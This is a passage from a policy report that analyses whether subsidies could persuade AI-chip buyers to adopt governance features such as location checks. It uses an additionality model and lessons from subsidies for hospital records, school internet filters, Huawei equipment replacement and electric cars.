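None of this helps much if the buyer would have accepted the condition anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Salesforce, one of the companies Commerce chose, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A loan is more likely to change the decision of a borrower that cannot get affordable commercial credit, unless a Chinese supplier offers that borrower both ungoverned chips and a loan.

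### Development banks and the poorest buyers

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) proposes using public finance for buyers of this kind. The paper is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting these models would push users towards less visible systems and deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign cloud companies. Governed chips could allow wide access while keeping some oversight.

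Development banks, technology cooperation agreements or dedicated funds would pay for the first governed chips in national health systems, farm advisory services and educational platforms. Gomes chose these uses because the benefits would be visible and the political risk low. Regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would run the bodies that check the chips' attestations, so that foreign suppliers would not control the process. Smaller countries would share technical staff through joint organisations, and public money would also pay for training national teams to test models and audit the records.

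Three initial rules would require the chips to keep a signed record of any training run above a set size, tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody could secretly copy them, and report their compliance at regular intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability but would not shut down.

These buyers matter very little for smuggling or frontier training. A health ministry that bought 200 H100-class chips for $5 million would need to run all of them for about four years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A hundred similar projects would use 20,000 chips. Even if all of those chips ended up in China, they would be less than a tenth of the estimated 225,000 smuggled there each year.

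The proposal would also do little to address the danger Gomes stresses most. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The first proposed rule would record only training runs above a set size, so it would miss one this small. Someone could also run it on a consumer graphics card with no governance features.

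The subsidy might still have high additionality in one sense, because many of these ministries would otherwise buy few or no AI chips. But the project would then be creating the computing capacity it governs. It could be a good way to improve a health service while doing almost nothing to reduce existing AI risks.

The best argument for the pilots is that a regional body could use a few hundred chips to learn how to run landmark servers and investigate failed attestations. Governments would need people outside the United States with these skills if they later agreed to verify training runs worldwide. The regional body could also find out how often power cuts and poor connections cause false alarms, which a trial at Bristol would not show.

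Health systems are a risky place to first try rules that restrict chips. If a hospital's connection failed, even a partial loss of chip capability could delay scans. A pilot could begin with location checks and signed records, and add restrictions only once the false-alarm rate was low.

A donor government could write these terms into a cooperation agreement fairly easily. A multilateral bank would have more trouble doing so if only American chips met the specification, since China is a shareholder in the World Bank and several other development banks.

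### Dependence, surveillance and unequal terms

Recipients' most serious objection is dependence on the supplier. Gomes cites the policy researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allies may avoid chips with a remote off-switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares such chips with the American F-35 fighter jet. It says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they feared US control through its software.

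Location verification adds little to a country's dependence on the United States, which can already stop future chip shipments. An operating licence would add much more, because the country could lose the use of chips it had already bought and installed if Washington refused to renew the licence.

The strength of the surveillance objection also depends on the chip feature. Timing a chip's reply reveals roughly where the chip is. G42's plan to track computing use could reveal more, perhaps even when a government agency was running a large project. Gomes cites a warning that governments could use chip controls to watch or shut down ordinary commercial activity they found inconvenient.

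Gomes proposes requiring several parties to sign before anyone can restrict a chip, and letting independent auditors inspect a permanent record of every restriction. This would protect recipients better than a supplier's promise. But the United States may refuse to let other countries block restrictions on chips it believes were smuggled.

Existing terms give recipients good grounds to complain of unequal treatment. Under the November rule, a Brazilian cloud company needs a licence to import advanced chips into São Paulo, while an American company can import the same chips there if it reports to BIS. G42 is a national champion, yet it may have to become American to keep its approval. The withdrawn draft would have made large orders about twice as expensive for foreign operators, according to Tom's Hardware. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft's broad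 scope raised concerns about the government using chip controls as leverage over allies.

The supplier usually replies that better verification will lead to more exports. CSIS recommends a voluntary version, in which companies that verify how they use their chips get simpler access to American technology. The UAE's experience seems to support this argument. G42 got approval for 35,000 chips in November 2025, announced its location checks in early 2026 and gained licence-free access that July. G42 credited "years of constructive engagement" and work by the UAE and industry to protect technology.

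But BIS had other reasons to reward the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS cited the country's defence partnership, its support for American security interests and its commitments to protect technology. The UAE had also agreed to invest in the United States. Qatar's QAI then got approval for up to 100,000 chips, nearly three times G42's first allocation. The published terms of that approval don't mention any chip feature.

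BIS could make the bargain more credible by publishing its terms. For example, it might promise an extra 10,000 chips a year to any approved company whose existing chips had answered 99% of their weekly location challenges. A recipient could then compare the cost of the checks with the value of the extra chips, without having to guess whether an investment in Texas would have worked just as well.

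## When does a subsidy change a buyer's choice?

G42 volunteered for location checks, while a smuggler would probably turn down almost any payment to accept them. A subsidy can only change the choice of buyers who would refuse the checks without it but accept them with it. We can use a small model to see how this affects the cost of a programme.

Let *r* be a buyer's resistance to a governance feature, in dollars per chip:

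*r* = *k* + *m* − *b*

Here *k* is what the buyer pays to install and run the feature, *m* is what the buyer loses because an outsider can monitor it, and *b* is the buyer's private benefit, such as better security or access to a market. For location checks, *k* is small, so buyers differ mainly in *m* and *b*.

Without a subsidy, the buyer adopts the feature if its resistance, *r*, is zero or less. With a subsidy of *s* per chip, it adopts if *r* is at most *s*. The subsidy therefore changes the choice only of buyers whose *r* is above zero and at most *s*.

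Suppose a cloud company expects location checks to cost it $50 a chip and lose it $400 a chip in business, but save it $150 a chip on theft insurance. Its resistance is $50 + $400 − $150 = $300 a chip. It would refuse the checks without a subsidy, but would accept them for $1,000 a chip, which would leave it $700 a chip better off.

### An invented example

Imagine 100 buyers, each of which buys 1,000 chips. All the numbers in this example are invented.

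- 70 are already-compliant buyers, with a resistance of zero or less.
- 20 are persuadable, with a resistance between zero and $1,000 a chip.
- 10 are resistant, with a resistance above $1,000 a chip.

If the government offers $1,000 a chip, 90 buyers accept and the programme costs $90 million. Of that, $70 million goes to buyers who already comply. Only the 20 persuadable buyers change their choice, so the government spends $4,500 for each chip they buy. Additionality is 20 out of 90, or 22%, and dividing the $1,000 subsidy by that share gives the same $4,500.

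A different subsidy would not help much. The table assumes that resistance is evenly spread within each group, up to $1,000 for persuadable buyers and from $1,000 to $5,000 for resistant ones.

| Subsidy per chip | Buyers paid | Buyers who change | Total cost | Cost per changed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 72 | 2 | $7.2 million | $3,600 |
| $500 | 80 | 10 | $40 million | $4,000 |
| $1,000 | 90 | 20 | $90 million | $4,500 |
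| $5,000 | 100 | 30 | $500 million | $16,700 |

Even a tiny subsidy costs more than $3,500 for each chip whose buyer changes their choice, because all the buyers who already comply claim it too. Raising the subsidy from $1,000 to $5,000 brings in the ten resistant buyers but adds $410 million to the total cost. That is $41,000 for each extra chip, well above the $25,000 price of an H100-class chip.

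Now suppose the resistant buyers account for 70% of the risk, for example because they are the most likely to resell chips to China. The $1,000 subsidy raises adoption from 70% to 90% but leaves the resistant buyers' share of the risk untouched. It may still help indirectly, because inspectors would have 10 unverified buyers to visit instead of 30.

The model also assumes that a buyer who accepts the feature uses it honestly. A smuggler who can fake a chip's replies loses little from monitoring, so they have low resistance and can take the subsidy while continuing to smuggle. Very high take-up could therefore be a sign that the feature is weak.

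### Who joins voluntary programmes?

In the example, 78% of the buyers who receive the $1,000 subsidy would have adopted the feature anyway. Real programmes have had similar results. *The Effects of “Buy American”* (Allcott, Kane and colleagues, 2026) studies US tax credits of up to $7,500 for electric cars. It estimates that 72 to 84% of recipients would have chosen an electric car without the credit, and that the government spent $26,500 to $36,500 for each additional electric car. *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs* (Boomhower and Davis, 2014) finds that about half of the participants in a large home energy-efficiency programme would have adopted the technology without a subsidy.

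Those buyers got a product they wanted, though. A governance feature offers its owner less, so fewer buyers may adopt it unpaid, and a subsidy could have higher additionality. Uptake of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives a rough indication. It became generally available at no cost in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Six months later, it covered about 100,000 GPUs, a tiny share of the world's AI chips. This suggests that most buyers have a resistance above zero, but six months is a short time, and some owners may prefer their own monitoring tools or not have got round to installing Nvidia's.

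If a government saves money by accepting the buyers who ask for the least, it may end up paying buyers who would have made the same choice without a subsidy. The US Conservation Reserve Program runs auctions in which landowners bid for ten-year contracts to take cropland out of production. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) used satellite data to compare landowners who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Three-quarters of the narrow winners would have conserved the land anyway. Landowners who asked for less money were also less likely to change how they used their land, presumably because many had land that was hardly worth farming.

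Aspelund and Russo still estimate that each auction produces $126 million more in social benefits than no programme would. A scoring rule that considered which bidders were likely to change their behaviour would add another $284 million. A chip programme could also score bidders on more than price, perhaps favouring young companies in countries with a lot of smuggling over universities with well-known data centres.

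A voluntary programme can also do harm because of who chooses to join. Under the US acid rain programme, power plants that did not yet have to limit their sulphur dioxide could join early and receive tradable pollution permits, based largely on their past emissions. Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, found that most of the plants that joined would have emitted well below their allocation anyway. Their owners could use the spare permits to cover pollution elsewhere, so the voluntary option probably raised total emissions.

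Looser export limits could have the same effect if a company got extra chips for checks it would have run anyway. Burga's proposal avoids this because it would not raise anyone's limit.

Montero points out that low-sulphur coal from Wyoming spread unexpectedly and made the selection problem worse, because it cut many plants' emissions at no cost to them. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds could similarly mean that buyers whom a subsidy might have persuaded already comply by the time it reaches them.

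Voluntary programmes can also attract the right participants. In *Voluntary Regulation*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish "selection on levels", in which participants gain without changing their behaviour, from "selection on slopes", in which the participants who join are those who change most. They studied a trial in which Medicare, the US public insurer for elderly and disabled people, paid hospitals a fixed sum for each hip or knee replacement and the care that followed. Medicare at first made participation compulsory in randomly chosen areas. When it made participation optional in half of them, about three-quarters of the affected hospitals left.

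The hospitals that stayed tended to be those that already had low costs and, to a much lesser extent, those that had cut their costs more during the compulsory period. Costs averaged about $25,000 per patient and typically differed between hospitals by about $5,000, while the programme reduced them by only about $250. Einav and colleagues still estimate that the voluntary version was modestly better than no programme. *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs* (Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, 2023) studied another Medicare payment reform and found no evidence that those with the most to gain from it were more likely to join.

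Self-selection may work less favourably among chip buyers than it did among the hospitals. A company that is diverting chips would have to change its behaviour the most, but it also has the most to lose from monitoring, so it may be the least likely to accept the subsidy.

### Attaching the feature to a larger grant

A government can reach resistant buyers more cheaply if it is already paying them for something else. Suppose it plans to give the 100 buyers $5,000 a chip towards new data centres, and it makes the feature a condition of the grant. Nobody's resistance exceeds $5,000, so all 100 accept, and 30 of them change their choice at almost no extra public cost. If the government created the grant only to spread the feature, it would pay the $16,700 per changed chip in the table.

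This works only if the buyer can spare enough of the grant. Suppose each buyer needs $4,500 of the $5,000 to make its data centre profitable, which leaves $500 to compensate for the feature. The ten persuadable buyers with a resistance of $500 or less accept. The other ten persuadable buyers and all the resistant buyers turn the grant down, so the government loses 20 data centres that it wanted.

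A grant condition influences a buyer most when the grant is generous, but a careful official tries to pay no more than a project needs. The condition also has no effect on buyers who never apply, and a shell company set up to smuggle chips is unlikely to seek a government grant for a data centre.

### Paying only for new adoption

If the government could pay only the persuadable buyers, it would spend $1,000 per changed chip instead of $4,500. It cannot observe how resistant each buyer is, but it could exclude anyone who already used the feature on a certain date. If 50 of the 70 already-compliant buyers had adopted it by then, the government would pay the other 20 and the 20 persuadable buyers, at a cost of $2,000 per changed chip. The rule would exclude nobody if it applied to a feature not yet on sale, such as a tamper-proof module.

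Buyers would also respond to the rule. In *Consumers’ Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, Houde and Aldy (2017) found that 70% of people who claimed a US appliance rebate would have made their purchase without it. Another 15 to 20% had delayed buying by a few weeks. A data-centre owner could similarly put off enabling location checks, or switch them off to count as a new adopter later.

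Bushnell argues in *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* that additionality rules tend to blur together adverse selection, which concerns who joins a programme, and moral hazard, which concerns what people do differently because the programme exists. A cut-off date reduces adverse selection but invites moral hazard, unless the government chooses a date before it announces the subsidy. Even then, companies may delay adding the next feature in the hope of being paid for it.

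The government could also pay according to risk. Allcott and Greenstone, in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs*, found that subsidies for insulation and heating did not closely match the environmental harm they prevented. This mismatch, together with inflated predictions of energy savings, made the programmes do more harm than good overall. A flat payment per chip has the same weakness, because it pays the same for a chip at a well-known university as for one at an obscure distributor. But paying more to suspicious buyers would reward companies for looking suspicious, so officials would have to base payments on characteristics that are hard to fake, such as the data centre's country.

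### Paying the designer

The government could pay a chip designer, rather than buyers, to build the feature into every chip. Suppose the designer in the example asks for $30 million, with $10 million for engineering and $20 million for the profit it might lose on sales. If all 100 buyers keep buying, the feature reaches 30,000 chips that would otherwise have lacked it, including the resistant buyers' 10,000, at a cost to the government of $1,000 per chip. This avoids selection among buyers, because nobody has to apply and every chip has the feature.

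Whether a subsidy changes the outcome depends on the chip designer, which may have planned to include the feature anyway. The designer knows its plans and costs much better than the government does. Because there are so few designers, one mistake could waste the whole budget. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement without mentioning a subsidy, though pressure from Congress may well have influenced the decision.

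The payment also fails if buyers can leave the feature off. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025, it was optional and customers had to install it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this could limit the software's use against smugglers. If the designer in the example supplied the feature on those terms, the 70 already-compliant buyers would switch it on and the other 30 would not. The government would have spent $30 million without changing anyone's choice. It could instead pay only for chips that keep answering location challenges after delivery, which would give the designer a reason to make the feature compulsory.

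Buyers can also choose another chip. Let *d* be the extra cost to a buyer of doing the same work on a chip without the feature, including any loss of performance. The buyer stays with the governed chip if *r* is at most *d*. If *d* is $3,000, the five most resistant buyers in the example switch to a rival. If the ten resistant buyers are equally risky, half of their 70% share of the risk moves to chips that nobody can check. The designer loses 5,000 sales, worth $125 million at $25,000 a chip, so it would probably want much more than $30 million.

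Buyers of electric cars similarly avoided a subsidy's conditions by leasing. Purchased cars qualified for the tax credit only if they met rules on assembly location and battery sourcing, but leased cars were exempt. Allcott and colleagues found that the share of buyers who leased rose by roughly 50 percentage points for cars assembled outside North America. Each dollar spent through this loophole produced only 45 to 68 cents of benefit.

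Chip buyers could turn to a rival designer, second-hand chips or rented computing. The government could pay every American designer, which would leave Huawei as the main rival and raise *d* considerably. It could also ban exports of chips without the feature. Buyers' choices would then change largely because of the ban, and the payment would mainly compensate the designers.

### How to measure resistance

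There seem to be no published estimates of *r* for AI chips, but a government could produce them. Most directly, it could offer cloud companies free installation plus a randomly chosen payment of, say, $0, $100, $500 or $1,000 a chip. Take-up at $0 would show how many buyers were already compliant, and the increase at each higher payment would show how many were persuadable at that price. The sample would have to include many small companies, because there are too few large buyers for a reliable random comparison.

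An existing programme could provide similar evidence. Boomhower and Davis compared households just above and just below the thresholds for larger subsidies. If a chip subsidy were higher for data centres with more than 1,000 GPUs, researchers could compare owners of 950 GPUs with owners of 1,050. They would need to check that companies had not split or merged their orders to qualify.

Auctions would also help if someone checked what the losing bidders did afterward. A bid covers the trouble of signing a contract as well as the cost of the feature, so a company that asks for $200 a chip may be willing to use location checks for free. If it loses and switches them on anyway, it didn't need a subsidy. Aspelund and Russo used rejected landowners in much this way, and had many to study in the most selective auction, where 82% of bidders lost.

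Nvidia may soon have the best data on this question. Its requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States but not American ones, so researchers could compare enrolment and orders in the two groups before and after it takes effect. A fall in foreign orders would suggest that some buyers objected to the requirement enough to bear the cost of switching to another chip. Researchers would have to separate that effect from the effect of the new export rule on remote access, which Commerce introduced in the same month.

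None of these methods would reveal much about smugglers, who would avoid a trial or lie in one. Their resistance probably depends on how much more a chip sells for in China than in Malaysia, and on how likely the checks are to catch them. Investigators could estimate the price gap from seized invoices and black-market offers. They would also need inspection records that show which kinds of buyer lose track of their chips, because *r* does not measure how risky a buyer is.

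## What happened in earlier subsidies with technical conditions?

Nobody seems to have tested how chip buyers respond to a subsidy for governance features, but the US government has attached technical requirements to money for other equipment. It has paid hospitals to use electronic records, discounted internet access for schools and libraries that filter it, reimbursed small telecoms carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and given tax credits for electric cars whose parts come from approved sources. These subsidies worked best where recipients were short of cash and had little objection to the requirement, and worst where recipients could get the same money without meeting it.

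### Hospitals and electronic records

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors payments for the "meaningful use" of electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to install software that an approved body had tested and certified. It also had to use the software for set tasks, such as recording patient data and reporting on the quality of care, and declare that it had done so. From 2015, hospitals in the Medicare part of the programme also faced penalties if they did not meet the requirements, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care.

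Some hospitals could not claim, which makes the effect easier to measure. Ordinary acute-care hospitals qualified, but rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals did not, as the American Hospital Association (2016) explains. Julia Adler-Milstein and a Harvard colleague compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones between 2008 and 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports how fast the share with electronic records grew in each group:

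| Hospitals | Yearly growth before the payments | Yearly growth after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adoption also sped up at ineligible hospitals, which gives some idea of what eligible hospitals would have done without the payments. If their adoption would have sped up by the same amount, the payments added 7.8 percentage points a year, or 39 points over five years. That is about 1,660 additional adopters. The government paid hospitals about $21 billion, or roughly $12.6 million for each one.

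*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that 98% of hospitals took part, so about two in five of those that took the money would otherwise have lacked electronic records in 2015. That is higher additionality than the electric-car credit or the farmland auctions had.

The true figure may be lower, because a psychiatric hospital may have less use for some of the software than a surgical one and so might have adopted it slowly anyway. The threat of penalties probably also drove some of the adoption. Many of the 1,660 hospitals would presumably have bought the systems a few years later, so the government was largely paying for earlier adoption. But adoption did last, and more than 95% of hospitals have installed electronic records, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

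The programme did much less to get hospitals to share records with each other. *The digital divide* attributes this to requirements that measured activity, such as the number of messages sent, and that some people described as a "check the box" exercise. Another likely reason is that sharing mainly helps other hospitals and their patients, while the hospital that shares bears the cost. That can't be the whole explanation, because hospitals were also slow to adopt some advanced functions for their own use. Still, this split between cost and benefit is discouraging for governed chips, since most of the benefit of a location check also goes to someone other than the chip's owner.

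Checking was weak in places. Doctors and hospitals mostly declared their own compliance, and auditors checked a sample afterwards. One federal audit of 100 doctors and other professionals found that 14 had received payments without meeting the requirements, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). The auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid professionals $729.4 million. Hospitals did better in a separate audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, which found $93.6 million in incorrect payments to them, less than 1% of the $10.8 billion it examined.

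The certificates were also limited because testers examined each product before anyone installed it. *Comparing the effectiveness* says the later checks in working hospitals "were never effective". In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large records vendor, paid $155 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its software. The software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that the company had instead typed in the 16 codes used in the certification test, according to Clinical Lab Products, a trade magazine. The company denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the claims, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

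A location check is harder to cheat in this way, because a chip cannot store the answers to random challenges in advance. Tests of usage metering and tamper resistance are easier to cheat. If a laboratory always ran the same ten training jobs to certify a meter, a designer could write firmware that counted those ten correctly but miscounted most others. The laboratory would need to vary its tests and repeat some of them on chips in working data centres.

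### Schools, libraries and internet filters

E-Rate is a federal programme that cuts schools' and libraries' internet and telecoms bills by 20% to 90%, with the largest discounts for poor areas. In 2000, Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which requires schools and libraries that receive the discount on internet access to block obscene images and, on computers used by minors, images harmful to minors.

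Schools must filter internet access to receive the E-Rate discount but cannot spend the money on filtering equipment, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction. E-Rate thus attached a feature to a larger grant, the arrangement that looked cheapest in the adoption model. Congress got filters into thousands of buildings at almost no extra cost to the programme.

It is hard to say how much of that filtering was due to the condition, because the condition applied across the country and left no good comparison group. Schools probably needed little persuading, since few parents or school boards want pupils to find pornography in class. Many schools and libraries filter far more than the law requires, according to *Fencing Out Knowledge*, the Benton Institute's summary of an American Library Association report. Some school districts blocked websites about China and Iran that were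 required reading for an advanced course. They may have wanted strict filters anyway, or feared losing the discount.

Libraries were more divided. The American Library Association challenged the law on free-speech grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld the condition six to three in 2003. Four justices reasoned that filters might block lawful material by mistake, but that an adult could easily have the filter switched off, according to Funds For Learning's *Supreme Court Reinstates CIPA for Libraries*.

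Some libraries gave up the subsidy. In 2001, San Francisco barred filters on library computers for adults and teenagers, and its public library went without the discounts that required them. Libraries could also give up only part of the subsidy, because the filter rule does not apply to those that claim discounts only for telecommunications service.

Counting the schools and libraries that leave E-Rate money unclaimed would greatly overstate the number that object to filters. Figures from Funds For Learning, a consultancy that helps applicants, show that schools with fewer than 300 pupils used 39.7% of their available support on average, while schools with more than 1,000 used 80.2%. Small schools have fewer staff to fill in the forms, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than stronger objections to filters. A chip subsidy could also lose small cloud companies because of the paperwork,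 and officials might wrongly conclude that those companies objected to being monitored.

The government checks very little. Schools and libraries certify their own compliance before they receive funding, and the law does not require them to track anyone's internet use, according to a summary given to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). Such light checking is tolerable when most recipients want the filter, but it would be useless against a company that was diverting chips, because the company would sign the form and keep diverting them.

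The filter rule covers a library's own computers, including those that staff use, but the American Library Association (2017) has long maintained that it does not cover visitors' laptops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees E-Rate, had not taken a position. So a visitor who brings a laptop may get an unfiltered connection in a library that fully complies. Similarly, if the condition on a chip subsidy covered only the chips it paid for, a company could keep 1,000 subsidised chips answering location challenges and ship another 1,000 to China. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover every AI chip the company owns.

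Of the four programmes, E-Rate is the most similar to governed chips in one respect, because a filter restricts what people can do with the equipment and some recipients object to it on principle. But a library that refuses to install the filter loses a subsidy for part of a modest internet bill, and its users can't easily move to a foreign competitor.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Many small American carriers, especially rural ones, had built their networks with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The FCC judged the equipment a security threat and in 2019 barred carriers from using federal telecoms subsidies to buy or maintain it. Congress then created a programme, widely known as "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers for removing the equipment, disposing of it and buying substitutes. Only carriers with 10 million customers or fewer qualify under the U.S. Code's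 *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*, so larger carriers must pay for any replacement themselves.

Most of these replacements probably would not have happened without the subsidy, though nobody seems to have measured this with a comparison group. A rural carrier gains little by replacing a working radio mast with another that does the same job. The FCC also tried to avoid paying for upgrades that carriers wanted anyway. Its reviewers check each claim against a catalogue of normal prices and compare what the new equipment can do with what the old equipment did. A chip programme could take a similar approach by paying only the price difference between a governed chip and an otherwise identical one.

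The main failure was inadequate funding. Carriers submitted reasonable costs of $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, or 38% of that. For several years carriers told the FCC that they could not finish, and in some cases could not start, without the rest. In December 2024 Congress authorised the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and most carriers had access to their full allocation by May 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reported that the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a spectrum auction.

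Progress sped up after the money arrived, though not immediately. Carriers had certified 13 of the 126 projects as complete by December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). By June 2026 they had certified 53, or 42%. Most projects had a deadline of 8 May, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the deadline. The FCC gave 26 participants more time in May and another four in June, according to Neenan's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

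Recipients faced other obstacles besides a lack of money. In the latest round of updates, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays in getting permits or site access.

The FCC checks compliance more thoroughly than the hospital or E-Rate programmes did. A carrier must report its progress every 90 days and its spending twice a year, and allow site inspections. If it breaks the rules and does not fix the violation, it must repay the full subsidy, a penalty as severe as the one for sharing technology under the CHIPS Act's China restrictions. It may also lose access to other federal telecoms subsidies, which could hurt a rural carrier even more. The FCC reports that, by its measure, fewer than one payment in a thousand has been improper.

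In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications, which it said had refused inspectors access to two premises. A fine of that size would not deter anyone hiding a valuable shipment of AI chips, so a chip programme would need to treat a refused inspection as grounds for repayment of the subsidy.

The rip and replace programme is a good guide to what would happen if a government paid data centres to replace ungoverned chips with tamper-resistant ones. Buying 100,000 chips at $25,000 each would alone cost $2.5 billion. Replacement would also be slow. Most rip and replace projects were still unfinished when the FCC reported in June, more than six years after the law that created the programme. Data centres tend to replace AI chips after roughly five or six years anyway, so a government might do as well by applying the tamper-resistance condition to their next purchase.

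If a chip programme did pay for replacement, the disposal rule would be essential, because smugglers would pay far more for used H100s than nearby carriers would for an American carrier's old Huawei radios. Letting owners sell the chips they replaced could increase the supply of ungoverned chips to China.

The comparison is much weaker for firmware features, because a data centre can update its firmware without buying new equipment. It would therefore avoid most of the costs and delays that held up the carriers.

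### Electric cars and the leasing loophole

The electric-car credit had the most demanding technical condition of the four, and buyers got around it most easily. From August 2022, a purchased car qualified only if its final assembly took place in North America. From April 2023, the government also split the $7,500 credit into two equal parts. One required at least 40% of the battery's minerals to come from the United States or a free-trade partner, or from recycling in North America. The other required at least 50% of the battery's components to come from North America. Only 10 of the 49 electric cars on sale that year qualified for the full credit, according to Fortune (2023).

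Leased cars were exempt from these rules because they came under a separate credit that Congress had created for commercial vehicles, which also had no limit on the driver's income. In late December 2022, the Treasury announced that leasing companies could claim this credit for cars they leased to ordinary drivers. A leasing company could then collect $7,500 on a Korean-built car and pass much of it on to the driver through lower monthly payments. Allcott and colleagues found that lease prices fell by $5,000 or more relative to purchase prices.

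Leasing rose from 9.5% of new electric-car transactions in the third quarter of 2022 to 25% a year later and nearly 45% a year after that, according to Experian's *New Electric Vehicle Financing Grows More Than 30% Year-Over-Year*. The share passed 56% in the third quarter of 2025, the credit's last (Experian 2025). Allcott and colleagues attribute about 85% of the shift they studied to the sourcing rules and the rest to the income limits on buyers.

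Some dealers went further and suggested that customers lease a car to get the credit and then buy it almost immediately. Allcott and colleagues checked Texas registration records and found that this rarely happened. Most people took the legal route that dealers advertised instead of this more contrived one.

Carmakers did little to meet the conditions in the short run. Most companies whose cars lost the credit kept the same assembly sites through 2023. Volkswagen moved production of one model from Germany to Tennessee, but it had begun the move before the law passed. The credits had a larger effect on which existing cars people chose. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without any credits, American companies would have sold 264,000 fewer electric cars a year, a fall of 32%, while foreign companies would have sold slightly more. A few years is a short time to move a car factory, so the rules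 might have influenced more factories if Congress had kept them.

The effect on buyers may not have lasted. Battery-electric cars fell from a record 12% of sales in September 2025, the credit's final month, to 6% in the first half of 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because people rushed to buy before the credit ended. But S&P Global Mobility (2026) found that among drivers who returned a leased electric car in the last quarter of 2025 and got another vehicle, only 47% stayed with electric and 41% chose petrol.

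Hospitals kept using their electronic records, presumably because staff had come to depend on them. A chip owner would not depend on a location check, and could switch it off more easily than a driver can change cars. This is another reason to pay the subsidy only while a chip keeps responding to location checks, rather than once when the owner turns the feature on.

Cloud rental could create a loophole in a chip subsidy, as leasing has in earlier subsidies. Suppose a government gave companies a 20% grant to buy governed chips, and a separate programme gave them 20% off rented computing on any chips. A company that disliked monitoring would rent. The cloud provider would then buy ungoverned chips, and public money would help pay for them. India already subsidises rented computing, and the EU plans to buy time on its gigafactories, so the risk is realistic. To close the loophole, both programmes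 would need the same condition.

Closing a loophole can also work against a subsidy's other goals. Allcott and colleagues estimate that applying the sourcing rules to leases would have cut leasing by about half but also slightly reduced the number of electric cars on the road. Some companies would likewise do without subsidised computing if all of it came with monitoring. That is acceptable if the subsidy's purpose is to control chips, but a ministry trying to build a national AI industry may disagree.

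### How similar are chip buyers?

The four groups of recipients differed in how much they needed the money, whether they disliked the requirement and what they could do instead.

| Programme | Did recipients need the money? | Did they want to avoid the requirement? | What could they do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Many did, especially small and rural hospitals | Mostly not, apart from the cost and effort | Keep their old records and, from 2015, risk a penalty |
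| E-Rate filters | Poorer schools and libraries did | Schools mostly not; some libraries strongly | Pay the full price and leave computers unfiltered |
| Huawei and ZTE | Yes | Mostly because of the cost | Keep the equipment, without federal subsidies to maintain it |
| Electric cars | Mostly not | Buyers had little reason to; carmakers could not comply quickly | Lease any electric car and still benefit from a credit |

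A young cloud company that has trouble borrowing is somewhat like a rural carrier. It may accept a condition it would otherwise refuse, because without the subsidy it would have to build a smaller data centre. A large cloud company is more like the typical electric-car buyer, who would have bought the car without the credit.

Chip owners have less reason to accept conditions than the hospitals or carriers did. Carriers did not object to Nokia radios as long as someone else paid for them. A cloud company may object to location checks because it fears losing customers, and reimbursement for firmware and servers would not cover that loss. Its objection is closer to San Francisco's, but it is commercial, so the government could in principle overcome it with enough money.

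Chip buyers' alternatives depend mostly on law. Today a company can usually buy the same Nvidia chip, leave the checks off and lose only the subsidy. The rural carriers had a worse alternative, because the FCC had already stopped them from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. If Congress required location checks on exported chips, buyers would be in a similar position, and a subsidy could help companies that could not afford to comply. Rip and replace suggests that combining a legal requirement with a subsidy can work if the government provides enough money from the start.

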